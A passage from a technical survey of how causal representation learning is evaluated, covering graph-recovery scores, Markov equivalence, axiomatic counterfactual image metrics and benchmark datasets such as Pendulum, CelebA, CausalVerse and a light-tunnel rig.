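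| G-CaRL | 0.764 | – | 0.440 |
| IDOL | 0.468 | 0.225 | 0.480 |
| CtrlNS | 0.432 | – | 0.600 |
| LEAP | 0.373 | – | 0.380 |
| Random ranking | – | 0.25 | 0.40 |

iCReN-T is far above chance on both graphs, while IDOL and LEAP are close to it. The standard deviation of iCReN-T's same-time F1 is 0.158, which fits only one pattern: nine seeds found all four arrows and one found two. CtrlNS scored exactly 0.600 on every seed, which looks more like a fixed output than ten separate estimates.

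Yamada and colleagues rank the strengths instead of applying a threshold because absolute strengths depend on the scale of the codes. Ranking the sources of one target cancels the target's scale but not the scales of the sources. Suppose a true parent has a strength of 0.5 and another code has 0.1. If the parent's code were ten times larger, its strength would fall to 0.05 and the other code would rank above it. Multiplying each strength by the standard deviation of its source would correct for this.

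Further tests show why MCC can't replace a graph score. When the true causal effects were linear, a case the method's theory excludes, iCReN-T still had an MCC of 0.913 and a lagged F1 of 1, but its same-time F1 fell to 0.275, about chance level. The graph also deteriorated faster than the codes as the number of factors grew. With 16 factors, MCC was 0.79, but same-time F1 was 0.14.

### Graphs known only up to an equivalence class

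Observational data often can't determine every arrow in a causal graph. Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences, and no amount of observational data can distinguish them without further assumptions. Taeb and colleagues give the standard test for equivalence, which is that both graphs connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, or places where arrows from two variables that aren't directly connected meet at a third.

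X→Y→Z, X←Y→Z and X←Y←Z imply the same conditional independences, so they form a Markov equivalence class. Researchers write this class as X–Y–Z, leaving an edge undirected if its direction differs between members. A method that returns the class has learned everything that can be inferred from the independences, but its score depends on how the evaluator treats undirected edges.

| Convention | Score for X–Y–Z when the truth is X→Y→Z |
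|---|---|
| Compare with the class of the true graph | SHD 0 |
| Assume undirected lines point the right way, as Yi and colleagues do | SHD 0 |
| Pick a member at random, as Kugler and colleagues do | SHD 0, 1 or 2, with an average of 1 |
| Count each undirected line as an error | SHD 2 |
| Compute SID for every member, as Peters and Bühlmann suggest | SID from 0 to 6 |

The range in the last row is the most informative result because it shows that the class leaves all six effects uncertain. *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* reports such lower and upper bounds. The second convention favors methods that return a class over methods that return a specific direction and are sometimes wrong.

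For Pendulum, the Markov equivalence class contains only the true graph. Pendulum angle and light position both cause shadow position and shadow length, and no arrow connects the two causes, so the colliders determine the direction of all four arrows. But methods based on independence usually also assume faithfulness, which means that the data contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The exact shadow equations violate this assumption. Light position and shadow position together determine the angle, so once both are known, the angle is independent of shadow length, even though the graph has an arrow from angle to shadow length.

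SHD between two equivalence classes can also be misleading. Taeb and colleagues compared three classes on 11 variables with the true class and measured how much worse than the true class each one fitted simulated data. The best-fitting of the three had an SHD of 11 or 12, depending on the version of SHD, while the next best had 2 or 4. SHD counts every differing edge as a separate error, although changing a single edge often doesn't produce a valid class. Taeb and colleagues instead count the steps between neighbouring valid models, which gives 1 for the best-fitting class and 2 for the next best. This takes a lot of computation, and their implementation handles classes with up to 13 variables.

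### How the benchmark decides the winner

Kugler and colleagues argue that a benchmark's design can determine which discovery method performs best. They compared three algorithms on simulated linear data. DirectLiNGAM needs non-Gaussian noise. FLOP searches for the equivalence class that best balances fit and simplicity, and the researchers drew a random graph from the class it returned. VarSortRegress relies on variance.

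On random graphs with 50 variables, an average degree of four and non-Gaussian noise, FLOP had a lower SHD than DirectLiNGAM, even though the data met DirectLiNGAM's assumptions and FLOP is guaranteed to recover only the Markov equivalence class. The classes of such random graphs are usually small, which leaves few edge directions undetermined. On chains without colliders, with the other settings unchanged, each class had 50 members. FLOP still connected the right pairs, but it chose the directions arbitrarily and had a higher SHD than DirectLiNGAM.

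FLOP got rapidly worse as the graphs became denser, and DirectLiNGAM failed as the noise approached a normal distribution. Stronger causal effects made variance a better guide to causal order, which helped VarSortRegress. The best method could also depend on the metric. On one set of random graphs, FLOP did best on SHD and DirectLiNGAM on ancestor AID.

Removing such a clue from the data may not make a benchmark neutral. One recent procedure standardises the variables while generating them, so that variance no longer reveals the causal order. Kugler and colleagues found that this also weakens the causal effects, which slightly lowered FLOP's performance. They conjecture that every benchmark favours some methods. They also question whether variance sorting is always an artefact, since some evidence suggests that real data can be sortable by variance too.

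Their experiments cover only measured variables and linear effects, and the conjecture is unproven. Still, the reversals are direct evidence that the best result on one family of graphs is a weak basis for choosing a method. The researchers recommend varying one assumption at a time until each method fails. For learned codes, the evaluator would also have to vary their scale, because a code's variance may reflect the units set by the encoder rather than the causal order.

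## Scoring counterfactuals

With a simulator, evaluators can compare a model's counterfactual image with the true one. For photographs and medical scans, they instead test for properties that every correct counterfactual should have.

### Comparing with the simulator's answer

The counterfactual error is the average distance between the model's image x̂* and the image x* that the simulator draws after the same edit to the same scene:

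Counterfactual error = mean d(x*, x̂*)

The distance d is usually a pixel error. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed, who describe this comparison in a 2022 study by Komanduri and colleagues, recommend adding a measure of object overlap such as the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that both objects cover / area that at least one covers

In the Pendulum scene with angle 20 and light position 80, setting the angle to 0 should shorten the shadow from 6.03 units to 3.25 without moving its left end. At five pixels per unit, that is a change from 30 pixels to 16. If the shadow is two pixels thick and the rest of the 96 × 96 image is exact except where stated, four possible outputs score as follows.

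| Model's image | MAE | IoU of the shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Correct shadow, every pixel off by 0.02 | 0.0200 | 1 |
| Old shadow left in place | 0.0030 | 0.53 |
| Correct length, five pixels too far right | 0.0022 | 0.52 |
| No shadow | 0.0035 | 0 |

The only image with a correct shadow has the worst MAE but the best IoU. However, computing IoU requires finding the object. A colour threshold may be enough for Pendulum, but realistic scenes need a detector, whose mistakes affect the score. IoU is also 0 for any two shadows that don't overlap, however close they are.

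Because a small edit changes few pixels, the evaluator should also report the error from returning the original image unchanged.

Even a perfect model may not match the simulator's counterfactual if the noise can't be fully recovered from the image. Several counterfactuals then fit the same observation, and the simulator uses its stored noise to generate only one.

### Composition and reversibility

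In *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) turned three axioms of counterfactuals into scores that can be computed without knowing the true counterfactual. Let f(x, pa, pa*) be the model's counterfactual for image x when its factor values change from pa to pa*.

**Composition** tests a null intervention, which sets every factor to the value it already has. The image should stay the same:

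Composition = d(x, f(x, pa, pa))

**Reversibility** tests whether undoing an edit restores the original:

Reversibility = d(x, f(f(x, pa, pa*), pa*, pa))

Lower is better for both. For an autoencoder, composition is essentially reconstruction error, but repeating the null edit can reveal more. On coloured handwritten digits, the distance from the original for one variational autoencoder (VAE) rose from 5.98 after one null edit to 17.36 after ten. Without its encoder, the same VAE draws a random image with the right factor values, and its score was 19.04. Ten null edits had therefore erased most of what was particular to each image.

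Composition is a weak test of abduction when the factors determine the whole image. Monteiro and colleagues found that a VAE scored 1.62 on 3D Shapes after both one and ten null edits. They explain that the model can generate the scene from its factor values without using the input image. A model that receives all four Pendulum factors could do the same.

Reversibility requires that the edited image still contain the information needed to undo the edit. If an edit makes a person bald, even a correct model may be unable to recover the original hair colour from the edited image. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) omits the reversibility score because some edits cannot be undone.

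*High Fidelity Image Counterfactuals with Probabilistic Causal Models* (2023) notes that reversibility follows from composition when the causal graph has no loops. That holds for the full axioms, but the composition score tests only null edits. A model can score perfectly on both composition and reversibility without matching any set of structural equations. Suppose an image shows a coin and a lamp with settings 0, 1 and 2. Editing the lamp between 0 and 1, or between 1 and 2, leaves the coin alone, but editing it between 0 and 2 turns the coin over. Null edits change nothing, and undoing any edit restores the image. But the coin shows a different side depending on whether the lamp goes from 0 to 2 directly or through 1, while a structural equation with the noise fixed allows only one coin value for each lamp setting.

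*Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* uses a stricter composition test that catches this fault by requiring the result not to depend on the route:

f(f(x, pa, pa′), pa′, pa*) = f(x, pa, pa*)

The paper builds its counterfactuals with optimal transport, which converts one distribution into another at the lowest total transport cost. Its model maps the image to noise, then maps the noise to the edited image. If the two maps are exact inverses of each other for each set of factor values, editing the image to intermediate values pa′ first recovers the same noise, so the final image is the same as if it had been edited directly.

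Guided diffusion models pose a different problem for composition. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in steps, and classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the requested attributes. At each step, the model combines a noise estimate e(c) that uses the attributes c with an estimate e(∅) that does not:

e = (1 − ω) e(∅) + ω e(c)

With ω = 1, the guidance has no extra effect. Users often choose a larger ω to make edits stronger, but the abduction step runs without guidance, so a null edit no longer reverses it. A smiling face might come back with a broader smile. Setting ω to 1 would fix this, but the score would measure a different procedure from the one that makes the edits. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (Xia, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) calls composition ill-defined for guided models.

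### Effectiveness

**Effectiveness** tests whether the requested change appears in the image. An anti-causal predictor Pₖ reads factor k off the edited image, and the evaluator compares the reading with the intended value:

Effectivenessₖ = dₖ(Pₖ(f(x, pa, pa*)), paₖ*)

The comparison dₖ is usually absolute error for continuous factors and accuracy or F1 for categories.

Evaluators should check the edited factor's effects as well as the factor itself. *Causal-Adapter* (2026), which adds causal controls to a pretrained text-to-image model, compared a correct and an incorrect graph on Pendulum. After edits to the pendulum angle, the angle error was 0.014 with the correct graph and 0.011 with the incorrect one. The mistake was visible in a downstream variable, shadow length, where the error after edits to the light was 0.051 with the correct graph and 0.104 with the incorrect one.

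Predictors can also learn shortcuts. In every ordinary Pendulum image, the pendulum and the light determine the shadow's length, so a predictor may learn to calculate the length from them without using the shadow itself. Suppose a model changes the angle from 20 to 0 but leaves the old shadow of 6.03 in place. The predictor outputs 3.25, the correct length for the new angle, so the wrong image passes. A correct image in which the user had set the shadow length directly to 5 would fail, because the predictor would still calculate 6.03 from the pendulum and the light.

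Predictor error could affect the Pendulum results for *Causal-Adapter*. The measured error in shadow length was 0.489 when the edit set that length directly, but 0.028 when the length followed from a change in angle. The generator may handle direct edits badly, but the predictor may also mismeasure shadows that don't match the scene's geometry.

Monteiro and colleagues measured the effect of such correlations by giving each digit a typical hue. In their confounded data, the hue varied around digit/10 + 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so by a simple calculation, hue alone would identify the digit about 70% of the time. A predictor that relied on hue would often classify a 3 with the typical hue of a 7 as a 7.

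The actual damage was smaller. The researchers trained predictors on a version in which 1% of the images had a random hue, then tested them on images where hue and digit were unrelated. Digit accuracy was 90.7%, compared with 99.2% for predictors trained on unconfounded images. Resampling the training images to weaken the correlation raised accuracy to 96.7%. The ranking of the generative models barely changed with or without resampling. But resampling requires at least a few images that break the correlation, so it can't be used on Pendulum, which has none.

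Attributes that should stay fixed can change without lowering a classifier's accuracy. Xia and colleagues found that guidance can exaggerate such attributes along with the edited one. If an edit to a man's age also makes his features more masculine, a gender classifier will still label him correctly, perhaps with more confidence. Comparing the classifier's predicted probabilities before and after the edit might reveal the change.

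### Minimality

**Minimality** asks that an edit change only what it should. This depends on the graph, since a change to the pendulum angle should also move the shadow. If J is the set of factors that are neither edited nor downstream of the edit, a direct score is:

Off-target error = mean over j in J of |Pⱼ(f(x, pa, pa*)) − paⱼ|

Scoring counterfactuals with predictors covers only the factors that have a predictor. For other details, *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) uses LPIPS to compare the edited image with the result of a null edit. Both images have been through the model, so their shared errors largely cancel. However, the score also counts the intended change, so a model that ignores every edit gets a perfect score of 0.

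Counterfactual latent divergence (CLD), which Sanchez and Tsaftaris introduced in 2022, tries to penalise both too much change and too little. Let D be the distance between the original and its counterfactual in a latent space, meaning the space of codes of a trained model. CLD depends on two proportions:

- p(same) is the share of real images with the *original* attribute value that lie at least D from the original image.
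- p(target) is the share of real images with the *new* attribute value that lie at most D from the original image.

CLD increases with both p(same) and p(target), and lower is better. Melistas and colleagues explain that the counterfactual should move far enough from the original class, but not as far as other real images of the new class. If the model returns the original image, D is 0 and p(same) reaches its maximum of 1. If it returns a random real image from the new class, p(target) is about one half on average.

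CLD has two weaknesses. It measures how far the image moved but not what changed, so a wrong edit of the right size can score well. It can also penalise a correct small edit. When a model adds glasses to a face and changes nothing else, the edited image may lie closer to the original than most other faces without glasses do, because nearly all of those faces belong to different people. Then p(same) is close to 1, as it is for a model that makes no edit. How often this happens depends on whether the latent space mainly reflects the edited attribute or the person's identity.

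### Returning the input unchanged

The identity map, which returns every image unchanged, shows why no single score is enough. Monteiro and colleagues included it in their test on unconfounded coloured digits, and the table gives the results for edits to the digit.

| Model | Composition | Reversibility | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity map | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.5% |
| VAE without its encoder | 19.04 | 19.04 | 97.1% |
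| VAE | 5.98 | 7.67 | 98.7% |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | 4.92 | 9.22 | 94.3% |

The identity map has perfect composition and reversibility, but its accuracy is about chance level for ten digits. The VAE without its encoder produces the requested digit but loses everything else about the image. Any evaluator can compute these two baselines and compare the other scores against them.

The choice between the last two models is less clear, because the GAN is better on composition and the VAE on the other two scores. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the scores can be used to decide which model is better only when one clearly leads on all three.

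Changing how many latent variables are inferred from the input can also improve one of a model's scores while worsening another. Monteiro and colleagues edited smiles with a hierarchical VAE, which represents an image at several levels of detail. When they inferred all 42 latent variables from the input, composition was 3.66 and the F1 for smiling was 0.848. When they inferred only eight, composition worsened to 20.89 but F1 rose to 0.933. Two papers could therefore report quite different scores for the same trained network.

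### The 2024 benchmark and a later result

Melistas and colleagues compared a VAE, a hierarchical VAE and a GAN on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and brain scans. They gave every model the causal graph and measured composition, effectiveness, realism and minimality. The hierarchical VAE did best on most metrics and datasets. After an edit to the digit, for example, a classifier recognised the intended digit in 97% of the hierarchical VAE's images, compared with 78% for the VAE and 45% for the GAN.

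Some results on faces were exceptions. With four attributes, the GAN had the best FID and the VAE had the best CLD. With two attributes, the GAN had a lower pixel error for composition than the hierarchical VAE (115 against 129) but a much worse LPIPS (0.290 against 0.063). The researchers judged pixel error uninformative for natural images.

Part of the hierarchical VAE's high effectiveness score on faces may come from patterns that classifiers respond to but people would not accept as the requested change. The model at first did not apply the requested attributes, so the researchers trained it further using classifiers. *Causal-Adapter* reports that the resulting edits contain artefacts biased towards the classifier. Predictors with a different architecture and training set would provide a more independent check.

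*Causal-Adapter* has since outperformed the hierarchical VAE on many of these scores. The table shows results for faces with four attributes, where F1 is calculated for the edited attribute.

| Model | Composition (LPIPS) | Age F1 | Gender F1 | FID | CLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.282 | 0.350 | 0.909 | 59.4 | 0.299 |
| Hierarchical VAE | 0.122 | 0.654 | 0.949 | 35.7 | 0.305 |
| GAN | 0.276 | 0.413 | 0.982 | 27.9 | 0.304 |
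| Causal-Adapter | 0.017 | 0.585 | 0.999 | 8.2 | 0.310 |

CLD ranks the four models in the reverse order of composition. This could mean that CLD penalises edits that keep the person recognisable, but the evidence is mixed. The CLD values are close together, and a version of *Causal-Adapter* that confines edits to smaller regions had a lower CLD of 0.301. On brain scans, the two scores mostly agreed.

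### Brain scans with unintended changes

Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025) applied similar tests to six models of three-dimensional brain scans in *Evaluation of 3D Counterfactual Brain MRI Generation*. The data comprised 4,578 scans of 1,511 people. Each edit changed the volume of one of seven regions and should have left the other six unchanged. The segmentation program SynthSeg then measured all seven volumes.

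Different models did best on different metrics. An ordinary VAE matched the target volumes most closely, with errors between 0.016 and 0.041, but its scans were blurred. A hierarchical VAE had a composition score of 0.000 even after ten null edits and a reversibility score of 0.003, but its errors on the target volumes were roughly two to three times those of the ordinary VAE. Near-perfect composition and reversibility with weaker effectiveness could mean that the model changes too little. The study doesn't report an identity baseline, which would show how much of each requested change the model made.

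All the models also appeared to change regions that should have stayed fixed. Difference images for one model show that enlarging the frontal lobe slightly altered the parietal lobes and the ventricles, and that shrinking the parietal lobe enlarged the frontal lobe. Edits to the insula shrank the neighbouring cortex.

The difference images are more convincing evidence that other regions changed than the table is of how much they changed. Sun and colleagues scaled the volumes to run from −1 to 1, so errors should rarely exceed 2, yet the insula errors reach 7.2 after edits to the frontal lobe. The errors are also almost the same across six models of very different quality. After edits to the insula, for example, the frontal lobe error lies between 0.766 and 0.776 for all six. A scaling mistake would explain both patterns more easily than six models sharing nearly identical faults.

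It is also debatable whether every other region should stay fixed. The study's graph has arrows from each volume to the scan but none between volumes, whereas in a real head, a region that grows must displace something. Off-target error rises with any such displacement, so it measures how well the model follows the assumed graph, which may be wrong.

Effectiveness also depended on the age of the people scanned. The training data covered people aged 55 to 96, and the researchers repeated the test on people aged 12 to 28. The ordinary VAE's error on ventricle volume rose from 0.028 to 0.488, while the hierarchical VAE's stayed at 0.082, so the hierarchical VAE now had the smaller error.

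### Comparing the scores with the true error

If the true counterfactuals are known, an evaluator can check whether the indirect scores predict accuracy. In *CEPAE*, Garriga, Sanz and colleagues (2026) did this for time series, motivated by the fall in a drug's sales when its patent expires. In their synthetic data, an event lowers a series by 0.7 at step 20, and an unrelated shock changes it at a later step. The model receives the whole series and has to add or remove the event while keeping the shock.

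The comparison covers three conditional autoencoders. CVAE is a variational autoencoder, CAAE uses adversarial training to remove information about the event from the codes, and CEPAE penalises the entropy of the codes. The table shows the results for adding the event.

| Model | True counterfactual error | Composition | Reversibility | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVAE | 0.144 | 0.116 | 0.127 | 1.000 |
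| CAAE | 0.087 | 0.055 | 0.069 | 0.997 |
| CEPAE | 0.066 | 0.051 | 0.068 | 0.999 |

Composition and reversibility rank the three models correctly, but effectiveness is highest for the least accurate one. The predictor used to measure effectiveness only has to detect whether the event occurred, which is easy from the output of any of the three models. On data based on real shop sales, CVAE had an effectiveness of 0.996 but a true error of 0.105. A forecast made without the sales after the event had a similar error, 0.101.

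Composition is a useful guide here because all three models respond to the event. Garriga and colleagues also trained CEPAE on the shop data without its entropy penalty, and its true error rose to 0.256. Almost all of this error was bias in one direction, as we would expect if the model left the series nearly unchanged. Composition would probably not reveal that fault, since an autoencoder without the penalty can still copy its input.

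The study also tests whether the counterfactual keeps case-specific details. The evaluator applies a shock to a few values after the event and measures how much of it appears in the counterfactual, where 1 is ideal and means all of it. In the test that added the event to synthetic data, CEPAE scored 0.95 and CVAE 0.46, in line with their true errors. But 1 is the ideal score only if the effects of events and shocks are additive. In the shop data, the event multiplies sales by up to 1.3, so removing it should shrink a shock of 10 to as little as 7.7.

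### Two coins that no test can tell apart

Perfect scores on all three axioms may not identify the right model. The two coin models introduced earlier, which agree on every observation and intervention, are a simple example. In both, X is the visible coin and U is the hidden one. Model A sets Y = U, and model B sets Y = X xor U, where xor gives 1 if its inputs differ and 0 if they match.

To apply the image scores, suppose each image shows X and Y side by side, and both are 0 in the observed case.

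| Step | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Abduction: infer U | 0 | 0 |
| Null edit | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 0 |
| Set X to 1 | X = 1, Y = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1 |
| Set X back to 0 | X = 0, Y = 0 | X = 0, Y = 0 |

The two models disagree about Y whenever X changes, but the following metrics don't distinguish them. Both models have perfect composition and reversibility. Both also have perfect effectiveness, because a predictor detects X = 1 after the edit. Their FID and KID scores don't separate them, because over many cases both models produce the same images equally often. Both also pass the stricter composition test, because neither model's answer depends on the route.

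If B is the true model, A gets Y wrong in every case where X changes, despite its perfect scores. A third model that tosses a new coin for Y would be right half the time, even though it fails half of the null edits. Minimality does distinguish A from B, but A scores better whichever model is true, because A changes only one coin.

Models A and B must both pass because both are causal models. As Monteiro and colleagues recount, Galles and Pearl proved that composition, effectiveness and reversibility hold in every causal model, and Halpern proved that the three are complete, meaning that no further axioms are needed. Any set of answers that satisfies the full axioms could therefore come from some causal model. The axioms do not refer to how the data arose, so they cannot show which model is right.

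Continuous factors allow the same ambiguity. Suppose uneven ground adds a random amount to the shadow's length in Pendulum, and that positive and negative amounts of the same size are equally likely. In one model, the amount stays the same when the pendulum moves. In another, its sign reverses whenever the angle is below 10. The two models produce the same distribution of images at every angle. But if we set the angle to 0 in the scene with angle 20, where the ground has added 0.2 to the shadow, the first model gives a length of 3.25 + 0.2 = 3.45, and the second gives 3.25 − 0.2 = 3.05.

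Choosing between them requires a further assumption. A common one is monotonicity, which here means that more noise always gives a longer shadow. A shadow that is unusually long for its angle then stays unusually long after the edit, which rules out the second model. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* extends this idea to images, where the noise has many dimensions. Under the paper's conditions, optimal transport gives a unique map from noise to image, although the map still depends on the noise distribution the researcher assumes.

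Assuming monotonicity would also lead us to choose model A for the coins, which is wrong if B is true. We therefore have to justify the assumption with knowledge of the mechanism. That knowledge is easy to supply for Pendulum, since a bump in the ground doesn't become a dip when the pendulum swings.

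## Test datasets and their known answers

Most of the scores described so far compare a model's output with a known answer, so the dataset limits which scores an evaluator can use.

### What each dataset supplies

Recorded factor values are enough to compute MCC, R² and the disentanglement scores, but computing counterfactual error also requires a program that can redraw a scene after an edit.

The table includes four datasets not mentioned earlier. Flow Noise, which Yang and colleagues introduced alongside Pendulum, has about 8,000 images of water flowing from a hole in a container. The two Shadow sets come from *Shadow Datasets, New challenging datasets for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) and show an object, a light, a floor and a shadow, rendered with the 3D program Blender. Causal3DIdent has about 277,000 rendered images of 3D scenes.

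| Dataset | Factors | Causal graph | New interventions and counterfactuals | Scores it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 4 | Written into the program | From the program | All four directions, but not T-MEX on the original images |
| Flow Noise | 4 | Written into the program | From the program | All four directions |
| Shadow-Sunlight and Shadow-Pointlight | 7 and 8 | Chosen by the designers | By rendering new images | All four directions |
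| CANDLE | 6 | No arrows between factors, which are confounded | By rendering new images | Reconstruction, disentanglement, IRS, UC and CG |
| Causal3DIdent | 10 | Chosen by the designers | By rendering new images | All four directions |
| CausalVerse | 3 to 129 per scene | Written into the simulator | From the simulator | All four directions |
| CelebA | 40 yes-or-no annotations, of which studies often use 4 | Proposed by researchers | None | Reconstruction, realism, composition and effectiveness; disentanglement only against the annotations |

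CANDLE is a poor test of causal discovery because its true graph has no arrows between the factors. A model that never outputs an arrow gets a perfect SHD, and recall is undefined.

CelebA's yes-or-no annotations also limit how high MCC can be, so a low MCC can come from the annotations rather than the encoder. Suppose a code measures exactly how broadly a person smiles, its values follow a normal distribution, and annotators mark the broader half as smiling. The correlation between code and annotation is then 0.80. For an attribute that 2% of the photographs have, the same calculation gives 0.35.

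### Gaps in the small synthetic sets

Sadeghi and Abd Almageed argue that a good dataset needs many variables, both numerical and categorical, and should follow real physical relationships. They also want it to contain confounders and the three basic patterns of a causal graph: the chain A→B→C, the fork A←B→C and the collider A→B←C. None of the four synthetic datasets they reviewed has all of these patterns.

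| Graph | Chain | Fork | Collider | Confounder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Flow Noise | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Shadow-Pointlight | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shadow-Sunlight | No | No | Yes | No |
| CelebA, smile graph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CelebA, beard graph | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Some of these sets are easy for causal discovery because of the patterns they lack. The Shadow-Sunlight graph has only colliders, so a method based on independence tests could recover it even if the method could not orient a chain. Flow Noise is harder because it contains a chain. Sadeghi and Abd Almageed describe this chain as going from ball size through the hole to water flow, although one would expect a ball to raise the water level rather than alter the hole. Under either reading, independence tests leave the arrow from ball size undirected.

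The smile graph has an arrow from an open mouth to open eyes, and smiling confounds this link because it affects both. The confounding is mild because smiling is one of the four annotated attributes, so a model can take it into account. A hidden confounder would be much harder to handle. CANDLE, which they did not review, has confounded factors but no causal links between them.

Pendulum and Flow Noise also contain no nuisance factors, which are things that vary from image to image but are not part of the graph. An encoder trained on these datasets therefore never has to learn to ignore such variation. The Shadow sets add nuisance factors.

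Newer datasets do not necessarily fill the gaps. *FlexCausal* (2026) introduces Filter, a set of 12,000 rendered images with six factors. The size and position of a filter determine the size of its shadow, while the filter's colour and the background's colour determine the shadow's colour. This graph has two separate colliders and no chain, fork or confounder. Filter is difficult instead because it has factors whose values form separate clusters.

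### The disputed CelebA graphs

CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs of about 10,000 people. Its makers designed it for recognising facial attributes, so it has no causal graph. Researchers select a few attributes and draw the causal graph themselves. The beard graph treats age and gender as causes of baldness and beards, and the smile graph covers gender, smiling, open eyes and an open mouth. *FlexCausal* uses the beard graph on 30,000 randomly chosen photographs.

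Sadeghi and Abd Almageed object that some of the arrows have no scientific support, such as the one from gender to open eyes. They also reject the arrow from age to baldness because some young people are bald and some old people are not. That argument is weaker, since a cause doesn't have to determine its effect, and the noise term in a structural equation allows for such exceptions.

The graphs can be tested more directly against the data. The beard graph implies that age and gender are independent, and the smile graph implies the same for gender and smiling. According to Sadeghi and Abd Almageed, the team that built the Shadow sets ran chi-squared tests on both pairs and found significant dependence. With 200,000 photographs, such a test would almost always detect a correlation as small as 0.01, so the dependence may be small, but it still contradicts the graphs.

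The same researchers then filtered the photographs until the variables within each of the two pairs were independent. Suppose 100 photographs show 50 young women, 10 older women, 20 young men and 20 older men. Discarding 40 of the young women leaves equal numbers of young and older people of each gender, so age and gender become independent. The filtering does not change how common baldness is within a group such as older men, so a model can still learn how baldness varies with age and gender.

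However, the filtered data can't count as evidence for the graph, because the filter guarantees that the test will pass. Filtering can also mislead a discovery algorithm. Suppose the true graph is a fork in which smiling opens the mouth and narrows the eyes. If someone filtered the photographs until mouth and eyes were independent, both would usually still be related to smiling. An algorithm based on independence tests would then infer a collider, in which the mouth and the eyes cause the smile.

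Sadeghi and Abd Almageed suggest instead that the tests failed because a hidden confounder influences both attributes. Selection could also explain the failures, since CelebA includes only celebrities. If the chance of becoming a celebrity depends on age and gender together, the two will be related in the photographs even if they are independent in the population.

A graph score on CelebA therefore measures agreement with the researchers' assumptions. If a model adds an arrow between age and gender to account for their dependence in the data, its SHD gets worse by 1, while a model that omits the arrow incurs no penalty. If a hidden confounder causes the dependence, no set of arrows among the four attributes is fully correct. Counterfactual scores have the same problem, because the graph also determines which attributes an edit should leave unchanged.

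### CausalVerse

Chen and colleagues built CausalVerse to combine realistic images with known answers. It has about 200,000 images and 140,000 videos, divided into 24 scenes in four domains:

- **Static images** (4 scenes) show people with varying poses, clothes and body shapes in different rooms.
- **Physical simulations** (10 scenes) show processes such as a cylinder compressing a spring, light refracting, or objects falling and colliding. Four scenes use single images and six use videos.
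- **Robotic manipulation** (5 scenes) shows robots carrying out tasks indoors.
- **Traffic** (5 scenes) shows vehicles in different cities and conditions.

The total number of video frames is unclear because the paper's abstract gives 3 million and its main text gives 300 million. The videos last between 3 and 32 seconds, so at 30 frames per second they would contain between 13 million and 134 million frames in total.

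For each example, the simulator samples some variables, such as mass and starting position, and derives others from physical laws. It then renders the scene and records the variables. Researchers can choose how many domains the data contain, how variables depend on earlier time steps and which interventions occur, so they can test a method on data that satisfy its assumptions and on data that violate them.

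The first image tests used three physical scenes that the team had not tailored to any method. The scores below are averages over those scenes.

| Method | Relation of the data to its assumptions | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient Change | Too few domains to separate single factors: four views, when n factors require 2n + 1 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Contrastive learning | Suitable for recovering blocks of factors | 0.43 | 0.97 |
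| Multiview | Suitable for recovering blocks of factors | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism Sparsity | The causal graph need not be sparse | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Supervised on the true factors | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Five methods for video did worse at separating factors. On videos of a falling object and of a robot, their MCC was between 0.17 and 0.25, while their R² was between 0.49 and 0.65. The robot videos have 57 factors, and by the rough calculation given earlier, even a random rotation of the true factors would have an MCC of about 0.3.

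Chen and colleagues then generated 40,040 new images of the spring scene, with enough views for Sufficient Change, to check whether satisfying an assumption helps. The method's MCC clearly improved, which supports the theory behind it, though this is a single comparison on one scene. Incorrect domain labels did more harm than having too few domains.

CausalVerse still uses designed graphs and rendered images. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its causal structures may be simpler than real ones and that its images lack natural noise, such as variation in a camera's sensor. The experiment described next suggests that such noise can matter a great deal.

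### A light tunnel with known controls

Real data with known factors are rare because the factors have to be measured directly. *The Causal Chambers* (2024) presents two computer-controlled laboratory devices that produce such data, one of which is a light tunnel. Gamella, Bing and Runge used a version of the tunnel to test three methods in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025).

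The tunnel has a light source with red, green and blue LEDs at one end. The light passes through two rotating polarizers to a camera, and sensors measure its intensity along the way. The five factors are the brightness of each colour and the angles of the two polarizers. A computer sets all five, so the researchers know their true values for every image.

Brightness at the camera is roughly proportional to the LED settings, and the polarizers dim the light by a factor of cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), where θ₁ and θ₂ are their angles. Angles of 30 and 10 degrees therefore dim it as much as angles of 50 and 30. Images of the two cases differ only in subtler traces, such as reflections from the polarizer frames. Those traces are enough to recover the angles, since an encoder trained on the true angles predicted them from the images with an R² of 0.993.

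The causal links between the factors are artificial, because Gamella and colleagues drew the control settings from their own structural causal model. The experiment therefore tests only whether methods can handle a real mixing function. To separate the effects of real images from other difficulties, they also trained a small network to produce noise-free images from the same settings, and simulated the sensors with equations.

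They chose one method from each of three families:

- **Contrastive CRL** compares undisturbed data with data from an intervention on each factor. It received 60,000 images.
- **Multiview CRL** looks for factors shared by different kinds of measurement, such as images and angle readings.
- **CITRIS** uses a time series in which the learner knows the target of each intervention. It received a sequence of 100,000 images, 80,000 of them for training.

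The table gives the main scores for the first and third methods, averaged over five training runs.

| Method and score | Real data | Simulated data | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive CRL, MCC | 0.285 | 0.891 | 1 |
| Contrastive CRL, SHD | 7.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
| CITRIS, average R² from each factor's own codes | 0.09 | 0.12 | 1 |
| CITRIS, highest R² from codes not assigned to the factor | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0 |

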